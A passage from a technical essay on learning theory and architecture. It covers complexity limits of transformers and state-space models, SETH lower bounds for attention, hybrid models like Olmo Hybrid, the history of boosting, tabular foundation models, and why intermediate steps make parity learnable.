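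where x_i is the current input and A_i and B_i are tables of numbers (matrices). Since this is only multiplication and addition, one can write the final state as a sum in which each input is multiplied by all the later matrices A. In S4, A is the same at every step, so the products are powers of a single matrix. In Mamba, A_i can change with the input but is diagonal, which means that each number in the state is multiplied by a factor of its own and never mixes with the others. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can calculate both kinds of product. These models therefore stay inside TC0, like one-pass transformers, and cannot track the cups if the usual conjecture holds.

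The same simplicity makes them easy to train in parallel. An older kind of recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step. This lets it track the cups with one layer, but nobody knows a general way to compute many of its steps at once.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found a compromise in which A_i depends on the input and can mix the numbers in the state. A matrix can then represent each shuffle of the cups, and multiplying matrices combines the shuffles. The computer can multiply the matrices in pairs, so the work still takes only about log n rounds.

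In their experiment, a single layer of this new model could learn to combine lists of shuffles of five objects, and so could a single layer of an ordinary recurrent network. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists got longer. They also needed more layers on a second task, even though threshold circuits of fixed depth can solve it. Either these models can express only some of what TC0 contains, or they have difficulty learning it, and the experiment can't show which.

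DeltaNet, an earlier design, needed only a small change to become a practical version of this compromise. For each token, the layer selects a direction in the state, removes some of what the state holds in that direction and writes a new value. Suppose the state is the pair (5, 1) and the direction is the difference between the two numbers. The original design could at most remove the whole difference, which leaves (3, 3). In 2025 Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues allowed the layer to remove up to twice the difference. Removing twice the difference gives (1, 5), so the layer can swap two items. The matrix that updates the state can now have a negative eigenvalue.

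*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) makes a similar change to a later version of Mamba. With the added operation, a single block learned to track permutations of five objects, while the standard version still made errors under the main training conditions.

### Why attention takes quadratic time

Nobody has proved unconditionally that attention needs quadratic time. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) notes that essentially all earlier lower bounds depend on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 2001.

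The hypothesis concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition specifies values for at most k variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods exist for any fixed k, but their advantage shrinks as k grows. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) states SETH as the claim that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a method that took 2^(0.9n) steps for every k would disprove SETH but not P ≠ NP.

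An argument from the 2000s shows how a conjecture about exponential time can rule out a faster quadratic algorithm. Take 40 variables:

1. Split them into two groups of 20. Each group has 2^20, or about a million, possible choices of values.
2. For each choice, write down a vector with one entry per condition. The entry is 0 if the choice already meets the condition, and 1 if it does not.
3. A choice from the first group and one from the second solve the problem together if, for every condition, at least one of the two entries is 0. In that case the product of the two vectors is 0.

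Comparing all pairs of N = 2^20 vectors takes about N² = 2^40 comparisons, the same as trying every choice of values. If an algorithm could find a matching pair in N^1.9 steps, it would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k, and SETH would be false. (The full proof also has to keep the number of conditions small.)

Attention also multiplies every query with every key. Josh Alman and Zhao Song used this similarity in 2023 to find out when a fast approximation is possible. The answer depends on how large the entries of the queries and keys are, as *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) summarises. If the entries grow more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in almost linear time. If they are as large as a constant multiple of √(log n), SETH implies that no algorithm can do this in n^c steps for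 any c below 2.

The threshold comes from the exponential function. If the entries have size B, the dot product of a query and a key, divided by the number of entries in each vector, can be as large as B², so the weight of a key can reach e^(B²). When B = √(ln n), this weight is n, and a single key can count for as much as all the others together. With smaller entries, the weights are more even and simple polynomials can approximate the exponentials, so the algorithm can rearrange the sum as linear attention does.

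So attention is fast to compute when it blends many tokens and probably slow when it has to pick out one, as in the phone book. An engineer can't use the theorem to tell whether a particular model falls in the fast case, because √(ln n) rises only from 2.6 for a thousand tokens to 3.7 for a million, and the proof leaves out constant factors. *Poly-attention* (2026) finds a similar division between small and large entries for more general mechanisms that compare more than two tokens at a time.

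### What approximation escapes

Alman and Song's lower bound applies to worst-case inputs and to approximations whose error shrinks polynomially as the text gets longer. A language model may tolerate much larger errors, and its queries and keys are not designed to encode hard logic problems. A fast method that fails on worst-case inputs could still work on nearly all real text.

In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), Alman and Hantao Yu avoided some of these loopholes by studying a task instead of the attention formula. The task is to compare n documents and find, for instance, the two most alike. They showed that under SETH or similar conjectures, no algorithm can solve such problems in subquadratic time. A transformer with one layer and a single attention head can solve them. A model that replaces attention with Mamba or any other subquadratic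 method must therefore lose accuracy on some inputs.

This too is a worst-case result. If a pair somewhat less similar than the best one is good enough, a program can use hashing to group similar documents, which leaves far fewer pairs to compare. Most prompts also don't require comparing everything with everything. For example, finding one fact in a document takes a single scan if the question comes first.

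Attention takes time quadratic in the length of the text, but its memory use can grow only linearly. A simple program might store the weight of every pair of tokens, while FlashAttention, the usual fast implementation, works through the pairs in blocks without storing all the weights at once.

### Doing more with less memory

Even memory that grows only linearly becomes large when a model reasons for a million tokens. In principle, long computations can use much less. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proved that any computation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine can be done with memory of order √(t log t). The best earlier bound, from the 1970s, was t / log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constants, the new bound reduces the memory from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million.

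In outline, the proof works like this:

1. Divide the run into blocks of b steps. During one block the machine can reach only about b cells of each tape, so a record of about b cells is enough to describe the result.
2. Each block depends on only a few earlier blocks: the one just before it, and those that last changed the parts of the tapes it uses.
3. Draw these dependencies as a tree with the last block at the top. A block that several later ones need appears in several places, and the machine calculates it again each time.
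4. Evaluate the tree. The obvious method keeps one record for each level. With t/b levels and b cells per record, this takes t cells and saves nothing. But in 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that needs only about b + (t/b) log b cells. It reuses memory that is already full, by adding new values to what is there and subtracting them later.

Choosing b to make the two terms equal gives the square root.

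Williams found this result very surprising because many theorists had long believed that no such saving was possible. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture. The result also implies that some problems solvable in memory n take nearly n² time on these machines, which is a small step towards separating P from PSPACE.

The theorem is useless as engineering advice because the recalculation takes too long. For a trillion steps, the tree has about 158,000 levels. If every block needed just two others, the tree could have more than 10^47,000 branches. Williams also knows how to extend the theorem to ordinary computers, which can jump to any memory address, only when the order in which a program uses its memory is fixed in advance.

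Engineers already trade time for memory in a milder way. In 2016 Tianqi Chen and colleagues showed how to train a network of n layers while storing the results of only about √n of them. The computer recalculates the rest as needed, which takes about as much computation as running the network once more.

Another way to save memory is to delete reasoning once it has produced an answer. In *PENCIL*, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to mark where it starts work on a subproblem, where its answer begins and where the answer ends. When the model writes the last marker, software deletes the reasoning and the markers and keeps only the answer. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026), which combines this method with a store outside the model's text, compares the method to a call stack, which lets an ordinary program set aside its current task, run a subroutine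 and return with the result.

Suppose a problem has ten parts, and each takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and ten tokens for the answer. An ordinary chain of thought grows to 10,100 tokens, and the model compares about 51 million pairs of tokens. If the model deletes the reasoning for each part and keeps only the answer, the text never exceeds 1,100 tokens and the model compares about 5.6 million pairs. These counts exclude the prompt.

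Deletion also removes a theoretical limit. A chain of thought of polynomial length can solve only problems in P. A model that can delete its work might run for exponentially many steps while holding only a polynomial amount of text at a time, as PSPACE allows. In practice, the short answer must include everything the model will need later, because the rest is gone. The method suits searches that repeatedly solve small subproblems, but not long investigations in which an early detail later turns out to matter.

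### Hybrid models

Attention is good at recall, while some recurrent layers are good at tracking changes. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey of the alternatives, concludes that both designs have limits that more parameters and training cannot remove. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues recommended combining the two. Several developers have since built hybrids, including Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

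At the sizes given earlier, replacing 24 of 32 full attention layers with recurrent ones would reduce the memory for a text of 32,768 tokens from 16 GiB to about 4 GiB. The eight remaining attention layers use nearly all of that 4 GiB, and their memory still grows with the length of the text, as it must if the model is to recall everything.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gave a different reason for Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model. Merrill and colleagues argue that an architecture should be able to express as many natural problems as possible, as long as it stays trainable and easy to parallelise. They chose DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues because these can track the cups, and they put an attention layer after every three of them.

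They also proved that combining attention with recurrent layers can do things that neither can do alone. In their example, a program has a long list of bits and five variables that hold positions in it. The program swaps the variables' values many times, then looks up the bit at the position in the first variable. Transformers can't follow the swaps if the usual conjecture holds, and a recurrent model with a small state can't remember the list. A hybrid can track the swaps with its recurrent layers and look up the bit with attention. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a related advantage without relying on a conjecture, for models with a fixed number of bits per value. The advantage remains even if the models can write a chain of thought of logarithmic length.

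Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. On the variable-swapping task, the hybrid's accuracy stayed almost perfect, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse as the task got longer. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at 128 swaps, and guessing would give 50%.

Merrill and colleagues compared the large model, Olmo Hybrid, with Olmo 3, an earlier transformer of nearly the same size in which three quarters of the layers attend only to recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of recall from long texts, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. More than half of that gain came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts; with the method used for Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9.

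The comparison that bears most directly on the theory gave a less convenient result. Merrill and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters and measured their average error, in bits per byte of text, on mathematics, code and general questions:

| Model | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 with attention | 0.698 |
| DeltaNet alone | 0.677 |
| DeltaNet with attention, negative eigenvalues | 0.669 |
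| DeltaNet with attention, no negative eigenvalues | 0.667 |

Mamba-2, which is limited to TC0, did worse than DeltaNet, as the theory suggests. But negative eigenvalues, which had helped a lot when the model had to track swaps, made no difference here. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that some other property of DeltaNet may explain its success, but they also think DeltaNet may be able to solve some problems outside TC0 without negative eigenvalues.

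There is a mathematical explanation of how expressive power could make training more efficient. It treats language as a large collection of separate skills and assumes that a model needs fewer examples to learn a skill it can express exactly. From that assumption, it follows almost immediately that a more expressive model learns faster. The assumption is reasonable, but the experiment with negative eigenvalues doesn't support it.

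Olmo Hybrid also lost some of its lead in later training. After the final stage, it solved 10.1% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, compared with 23.5% for Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues largely reused Olmo 3's data for this later training and suspect that it suits the hybrid less well. Rounding errors also accumulated in the recurrent state, and the settings that prevented this made the model much slower.

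In this case theory helped to choose a component before the large model existed, but its contribution was limited because DeltaNet dates from 2021, other developers had already built hybrids, and Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use related layers without negative eigenvalues. The theorem about swapped variables requires only one change from one type of layer to the other. Merrill and colleagues chose the ratio of three recurrent layers to each attention layer by comparing models trained with different ratios.

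## Boosting, an algorithm that came from a question in learning theory

Boosting builds one accurate predictor out of many poor ones. Unlike Olmo Hybrid, which combined parts that engineers already had, it began as a theoretical question, posed in 1988, about what a learner can do in polynomial time. The theorists who asked it had no boosting algorithm and weren't sure that one could exist.

### Valiant's model of learning

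Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, wanted a model of learning as precise as the existing models of calculation. In his model, examples come at random from some unknown distribution, and the learner has to find a rule that separates positive examples from negative ones. In the form that later became standard, a class of rules is learnable if a single algorithm meets three demands for every rule in the class and every distribution:

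1. The rule it finds is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples.
2. It succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. (Any sample may be an unlucky one.)
3. Its running time is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, and the sizes of the examples and the true rule.

Theorists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

Suppose a machine has 20 warning lights and breaks down exactly when certain lights are all on. The learner starts with the rule that all 20 must be on. Whenever it sees a breakdown, it crosses off the lights that were off. Valiant's bound on the number of examples is 2h(S + ln h), where S is the number of lights and 1/h is both the permitted error and the permitted chance that the learner fails. If both are 1%, 4,921 breakdowns are enough, whatever distribution they come from. With 100 lights, about 21,000 breakdowns and two million checks are enough, although there are about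 10^30 possible sets of lights.

Without the third demand, the time limit, a learner could try every rule up to a certain length and keep one that fits the data. Valiant already noted that this limit probably makes some easily computed functions, such as good ciphers, impossible to learn.

### Slightly better than guessing

Michael Kearns and Valiant then relaxed the demand for accuracy. A weak learner only has to find a rule with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, where the edge γ may be small but must not shrink faster than polynomially. It still has to do this for every distribution. They asked whether every class with a weak learner also has a strong learner, which can make the error arbitrarily small.

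In a class project, *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, Kearns (1988) called the question of whether weak learning implies strong learning "inherently a computational one". Weak learning requires about as many examples as strong learning, so the data already contain enough information for strong learning. He showed that the answer is yes if both learners may take exponential time, which left the question open only when their time is limited.

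Kearns also showed that it is not enough to run the weak learner many times on the same distribution and let the resulting rules vote. In his example, translated into warning lights, the machine has five lights and breaks down whenever the first is on. In 1% of breakdowns, the fifth light is off. The weak learner crosses off lights as before, but stops once its rule covers just over half of the breakdowns. In at least 99% of runs, it stops before encountering one of these rare cases, so its rule still requires the fifth light to be on. The majority vote is therefore wrong on these cases, however many times the learner runs.

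A successful method also has to use the guarantee that the weak learner works for every distribution. Suppose 1% of the examples are trivial and the rest depend on a problem that nobody can solve efficiently. A learner that answers the trivial ones and guesses the others is right 50.5% of the time, and no efficient learner can do much better on this distribution.

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the answer is yes, without any unproven conjecture. His construction changes the distribution so that the weak learner has to find something new:

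1. Run the weak learner on the original examples to get a first rule.
2. Choose examples so that the first rule is right exactly half the time, and run the weak learner on those.
3. Run it a third time, using only examples on which the first two rules disagree.
4. Let the three rules vote.

If each rule has an error of at most α on its own examples, the vote has an error of at most 3α² − 2α³, the same as for three voters who make their mistakes independently. An error of 40% falls to 35.2%. Combined rules can then replace the weak ones in another vote. Six such levels reduce the error to about 0.24% and use up to 3^6 = 729 weak rules.

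A learner generally needs about a hundred times as many examples to reduce its error from 1% to 0.01%. Schapire's theorem has the surprising consequence that the memory it needs grows only like a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the error, so it can discard most examples after using them. Schapire also suggested that the construction might help improve mediocre learning algorithms in practice.

### AdaBoost

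Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, replaced the nested votes with a single large one and proved that his method combines the smallest possible number of rules. But it had to know the edge γ in advance, which is rarely possible in practice. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, removed this requirement. They had been studying a gambler who divides his bets among several friends according to how well each has done, and they adapted the solution to boosting. The resulting algorithm, AdaBoost, works on a fixed set of N training examples:

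1. Give every example the weight 1/N.
2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a rule, and add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. The sum is the rule's error ε.
3. Multiply the weight of every example that the rule got right by β = ε/(1 − ε), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Go back to step 2 until there are T rules.
5. To classify something new, let the rules vote, giving each a vote of ln(1/β).

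For instance, take ten examples and three rules, each of which gets a different three examples wrong:

| Round | Weighted error ε | Vote ln(1/β) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.85 |

After the first round, the three examples the first rule got wrong carry as much total weight as the seven it got right. The first rule therefore does no better than a coin toss on the reweighted examples, and the weak learner has to find a different one. Any two of the three rules can outvote the third, and at most one rule gets any given example wrong, so the final vote gets all ten right.

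A short calculation bounds the training error, the fraction of training examples that the vote gets wrong. To keep it simple, suppose that every rule has the same error ε = 1/2 − γ, and leave out the rescaling:

1. In each round, the examples that the rule gets wrong keep their share ε of the weight. The share of the others falls from 1 − ε to (1 − ε)β, which is also ε. The total is therefore multiplied by 2ε each round and ends at (2ε)^T.
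2. If the final vote gets an example wrong, at most half of the rules got it right. Its weight was multiplied by β at most T/2 times, so it kept at least β^(T/2) of its original weight.
3. These examples cannot weigh more than all the examples together. The training error times β^(T/2) is therefore at most (2ε)^T.

Dividing and substituting 1/2 − γ for ε gives

training error ≤ (1 − 4γ²)^(T/2) ≤ e^(−2γ²T).

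With an edge of γ = 0.1, so that each rule is right 60% of the time, 500 rounds guarantee that the vote gets at most e^(−10), or about 0.00005, of the training examples wrong. On 20,000 examples that is less than one mistake, so the vote makes none. Reaching the 0.24% of Schapire's six levels takes about 300 rules instead of 729. With a smaller edge of γ = 0.01, the e^(−10) guarantee takes 50,000 rounds.

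The bound holds only if the weak learner keeps finding rules with an edge over chance, and Freund and Schapire expected its errors to increase as the weight moved to harder examples. With imperfect data, the edge can disappear entirely. If two identical medical records have opposite diagnoses, every rule is exactly 50% accurate when each record carries half the weight. Simple rules also have no edge on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. On random eight-bit strings, any rule that reads fewer than eight bits is right half the time, so boosting has no edge to start from. The theorem does not establish which real problems give simple rules an edge.

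### A success that the first bounds did not explain

A low training error is weak evidence that a rule will work on new data, since a table of stored answers has no training error. Freund and Schapire bounded the error on new data using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a class of rules can label in every possible way. A vote among more rules can label examples in more ways. For weak rules of VC dimension 2 and 500 rounds, their formula gives an upper limit of about 31,000 on the vote's VC dimension. At that limit, the standard theorem needs about 125 million training examples to guarantee that the error on new data is within ten percentage points of the training error.

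The bound also gets worse with every round, which suggests stopping early. But Schapire, Freund and colleagues reported in *Boosting the margin* (1997) that in experiments the error on new data usually did not rise, even after many rounds. They proposed an explanation based on the margin, which is the share of the vote for the right answer minus the share for the wrong one. In the example with ten cases, the margin is 1 for the case that all three rules get right, but only about 0.08 for the three cases that the last rule gets wrong. Further rounds can increase the small margins after the training error has reached zero, and a bound based on margins doesn't get worse with the number of rounds. This explanation is incomplete, because Leo Breiman soon found a variant of boosting that achieved larger minimum margins but often predicted worse.

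Practitioners adopted AdaBoost because it performed well on new data, which the first theory had given them little reason to expect, and not because of its polynomial-time guarantee. Still, the limit on time raised the question that led to a usable algorithm. That is far more than most theorems about transformers have achieved, and it reverses LeCun's order, in which theorists follow inventors.

### Boosted trees and their neural rivals

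Around 2000, statisticians showed that AdaBoost reduces a particular measure of error one rule at a time. In 2001 Jerome Friedman published gradient boosting, which does the same for many other measures. It is the version of boosting that engineers use most, but it lacks the guarantee altogether. Its weak rules are usually small decision trees, each a short series of questions such as whether a house has more than three bedrooms.

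To predict house prices, for example, gradient boosting starts from the average price, say 250,000 dollars. For a house that sold for 300,000, the error is 50,000. The first tree learns to predict such errors from the houses' features. If the tree predicts an error of 40,000 for this house, the algorithm adds a fraction of that, perhaps a tenth, which brings the estimate to 254,000. The next tree learns from the errors that remain. For other measures of error, each tree learns the direction in which the predictions should change.

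XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which appeared between 2016 and 2018, made boosted trees fast on large tables and added ways to handle missing values and categorical data. For many years boosted trees were the best method for tabular data, especially in industry and data science competitions, according to *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026).

Boosted trees no longer have a clear lead on tabular data. In *TabArena* (2025), a comparison of 16 models on 51 small to medium-sized datasets, the better neural networks matched or beat boosted trees. So did tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them synthetic. Such a model reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without further training.

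*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used far more datasets. On the 1,815 small enough for TabPFN, an early foundation model, it compared TabPFN with the best of several boosted trees and the best of several ordinary neural networks. The boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the datasets, the neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. All the models had default settings, which may have hurt the trees, since careful tuning often improves them. Trees tended to win when the columns contained very uneven values. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to trees using only the order of the values, but they had already transformed the numerical columns by rank for every model, which should have removed most of that advantage.

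Neuralk-AI reports in *Seldon TFM family* (2026) that newer foundation models rank above tuned tree ensembles on the official TabArena leaderboard of 16 November 2026. The company develops such models, and its own ranks fourth among 109 entries. Its commercial interest matters less here than it would for its private tests, because the leaderboard is independent. Boosted trees are still faster than ordinary neural networks, and *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) describes them as a reference point for practical deployments.

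The new rivals to boosted trees also came from theory. TabPFN and most of its successors learn to approximate a weighted average over all the processes that might have generated a table, much as Solomonoff's predictor averages over programs. The exact average takes too much computation, so the developers draw synthetic tables from a chosen set of processes and train a transformer to predict their missing labels. The model's success on a real table depends on how closely that table resembles the synthetic ones. Some developers generate part of the training data with tree ensembles, to include the sharp steps that boosted trees handle well.

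Parity remains difficult for many of these models. In a test that Neuralk-AI designed, each label was the parity of eight bits, and 5% of the labels were flipped, so the best possible accuracy was about 95%. Three of the ten foundation models achieved it, a fourth came close, and the other six stayed below 70%.

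## Why training on intermediate steps makes hard tasks learnable

Boosting fails on parity because it has no better-than-chance rules to combine, and neural networks trained in the usual way fail too. A small network can compute the parity of any subset of 50 bits, and about 60 examples are enough to identify the subset, but the trained network does no better than guessing. The task becomes easy to learn if the examples also include partial results.

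A learner can fail because its network cannot represent the function, because several functions fit the data, or because finding the right one takes too long. Limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass cause the first kind of failure, and a chain of thought relaxes them by allowing more computation. Training on intermediate steps can also help with the third kind, because without those steps the search may be infeasible even when the network is large enough and the data are sufficient.

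### Small circuits that nobody can learn

In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed that, if one-way functions exist, some functions have small circuits but cannot be learned by any efficient algorithm from examples of inputs and outputs. For these functions, a compact solution exists and the only obstacle is finding it. Danhofer and colleagues point out that this holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, so a better architecture cannot remove the obstacle.

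The construction uses a pseudorandom generator that everyone knows, say one that stretches a seed of 128 bits into 256. The function works like this:

1. Choose a secret key of 128 random bits.
2. Run the generator on the key and cut the result into a left half and a right half of 128 bits each.
3. If the first input bit is 0, keep the left half. If it is 1, keep the right half.
4. Run the generator on the half just kept, and let the next input bit choose again. Continue until the input runs out.
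5. Output the first bit of the last half.

Anyone who has the key can evaluate the function on a 100-bit input by running the generator 100 times. To a learner without the key, the outputs look like coin flips. If the learner could predict a new output noticeably better than chance, it could be used to distinguish the generator's output from real coin flips, which by assumption no efficient algorithm can do. This holds even if the learner can choose the inputs.

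Normally, 140 examples are enough to identify the key, because there are 2^128 possible keys and each example should rule out about half of the wrong ones. A learner with unlimited time could find the right one by trying every possible key.

This is an average-case result, since almost every key gives a function that is hard to learn. But cryptographers designed these functions, and the theorem doesn't show that they resemble anything people want a machine to learn.

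### Parity and the missing signal

Parity is a simpler example with a different kind of obstacle. Someone secretly selects some of 50 bits, and the label of each example is 1 if the number of ones among the selected bits is odd. There are 2^50 possible selections, or about 10^15. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong selections. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong selection still fits is below one in a thousand.

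Nobody has to try all the selections, because each example is an equation. Take three bits, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1 for the selected bits and 0 for the others. Suppose the input 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1 and 111 has the label 0. Then, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0,

v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third gives v₃ = 1. The second then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1, so the selected bits are the first and third. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving several equations at once. For 50 bits it takes on the order of 50³ = 125,000 steps, which a laptop performs in a fraction of a second.

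Neural networks are much worse at learning parity. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer and ten hidden units per input bit, more than enough to represent any parity. The networks did worse as the number of bits increased, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

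To see why, consider what gradient descent has to go on. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would reduce the error fastest. If p(x) is the network's output and h(x) is the correct label, written as +1 or −1, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the average over all inputs of

(p(x) − h(x)) × ∇p(x),

where ∇p(x) lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Only the average of h(x) × ∇p(x) depends on the target. It measures how strongly the target is correlated with the network's response to changes in its weights.

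Different parities are completely uncorrelated with each other, and no function can be strongly correlated with many uncorrelated ones. Its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own average square. Let G² be the average squared size of ∇p(x). The 2^50 parities have to share that total, so on average the squared signal about the target is at most

G² / 2^50.

The signal is then typically no larger than G/2^25, or G divided by about 34 million. If the learner estimates the gradient from a million random examples, the sampling error is around G/1,000, more than 30,000 times as large as the signal. The learner would need about 2^50 examples for every training step to reduce the error to the size of the signal.

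The bound applies to any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to the gradient-based method rather than the network. They also stress that the problem is hard because the learner does not know which bits matter. By contrast, the parity of all the bits is a single known function, and a suitable recurrent network can learn it.

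The formal argument assumes that the learner receives only gradients averaged over all inputs, with a small error. A gradient from a single example still contains that example's label, and enough labelled examples determine the parity. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) therefore points out that the bound alone does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a few at a time, must fail. It suggests that gradient descent could learn random parities in polynomial time from a carefully prepared starting network. A follow-up, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), proves that stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that any polynomial-time method can. The proof builds the starting network so that training makes it carry out the other method. Nobody trains networks like this in practice, but the result confirms that the obstacle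 belongs to ordinary training and that a better method can remove it, unlike the obstacle in the secret-key case, which no method can remove.

Gaussian elimination needs correct labels, though. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a set of 50 equations is free of errors about 8% of the time, so a few dozen attempts are enough. A problem with 1,000 bits needs 1,000 equations, and the chance that they are all correct is less than one in 10^22. All known methods for learning parity from noisy labels take more than polynomial time as the number of bits grows, and cryptographers have built ciphers that rely on that difficulty.

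### What partial results change

Suppose the selected bits are numbers 3, 17, 20 and some others. Each training example now includes the running parity: bit 3, then the parity of bits 3 and 17, then the parity of bits 3, 17 and 20, and so on. The learner predicts each value from the input and the values before it.

Every value after the first combines the previous one with a single new bit, and there are only 50 candidates for that bit. Checking 50 candidates for each of at most 50 values takes at most 2,500 comparisons, whereas the original problem had 2^50 candidates. The bound on the gradient also rises, because the total is divided among only 50 candidates for each value. The squared signal may therefore be as large as G²/50, and the signal as large as about a seventh of G. This upper limit does not prove that training will succeed, but it removes the earlier reason to expect failure.

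Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a similar idea on pictures. Each example consisted of k small images of a straight line that sloped up or down, and the label depended on whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. One network learned from this label alone, while a second with the same architecture also learned the direction of each line. The second network did better after 2,500 training steps than the first did after 20,000. The gap widened rapidly as k increased, until the first network made no progress. The first network's gradients were also noisier and less informative, as the theory predicts.

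These experiments show what goes wrong without intermediate labels. In 2022 Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that, for models that read and write sequences, training on text that includes intermediate results can make a task learnable if the task breaks into polynomially many simple parts, each of which depends on a fixed number of earlier results. This holds even for tasks that are unlearnable without the intermediate results, such as random parities. The condition is close to compositional sparsity, but it also requires the training data to include the intermediate results.

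Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended the result to a one-layer transformer in 2024. With correct partial parities in the training text, their model learns the task in a single gradient step. It can still learn efficiently when it must continue from its own partial answers during training, provided that extra data are used to check its steps. They also proved that gradient methods with limited precision need a very large number of steps when trained only on final answers. The transformer is heavily simplified. The part that combines two bits is fixed in advance, so training only determines which positions to use, and the number of selected bits must be a power of two.

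### Malach's theorem

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even a linear next-token predictor can learn any efficiently computable function, including parity, from suitable training data. A linear predictor adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total passes a threshold, so in a single step it cannot even decide whether two bits differ.

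A linear predictor can tell whether two bits, a and b, differ if it writes down one intermediate step. It first writes c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then answers 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Both steps are linear threshold tests. If a and b are both 1, then c is 1 and a + b − 2c is 0, so the answer is 0. If only one of them is 1, then c is 0 and a + b − 2c is 1, so the answer is 1.

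The general argument has the same form. A linear threshold can compute each gate of the function's circuit. The training data list the value of every gate in order, so the predictor can learn a separate linear rule for each gate instead of learning the whole function at once. Learning a linear rule from examples that some linear rule fits perfectly is one of the easiest problems in machine learning. Danhofer and colleagues derive essentially the same result from compositional sparsity.

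Errors can accumulate over a long chain. If each token is wrong with probability e when all earlier tokens are correct, a chain of T tokens contains an error with probability at most T × e. An error rate of 0.001% per token is low enough to get 99% of 1,000-token chains entirely right. Reaching that rate takes more examples, but the number remains polynomial.

Malach also trained a linear network on short children's stories and a shallow nonlinear network on multiplication with the steps written out. Both performed surprisingly well for such simple models, and Malach concluded that much of the power of language models may come from next-token training rather than their particular architecture. Architecture still matters, however, because a linear predictor may need a very long chain to do what a transformer does in one pass, and the theorem allows chains of any polynomial length.

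It also allows a different rule for every position in the chain, whereas a real language model uses the same weights throughout. In 2025, Nirmit Joshi and colleagues instead studied a single rule applied repeatedly. They proved that the number of examples then need not grow with the length of the chain, because every step provides evidence about the same rule. For linear threshold rules, an efficient algorithm can learn from complete chains, while learning from the final answers alone is intractable under a standard hardness assumption. To handle every efficiently computable function, their rule also has to look up particular earlier tokens, which is roughly what attention does. They had not set out to justify attention, so this result gives a little support to deriving designs from limits on time.

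### Someone has to know the steps

These theorems imply that training data should include the intermediate steps. But Malach's theorem guarantees only that suitable data exist. Anyone who can write out the value of every gate already has a program for the function, so the theorem describes how to teach a network a known procedure, not how to discover one.

The function with the secret key illustrates this. If the examples list the half kept at each stage, then two examples, one for an input that starts with 0 and one for an input that starts with 1, reveal both halves of the generator's first output. Because the generator is public, anyone can then compute the function on every input, as if they had the key. The hardness theorem therefore applies to this function when the data omit the steps, and Malach's theorem applies when the data include them.

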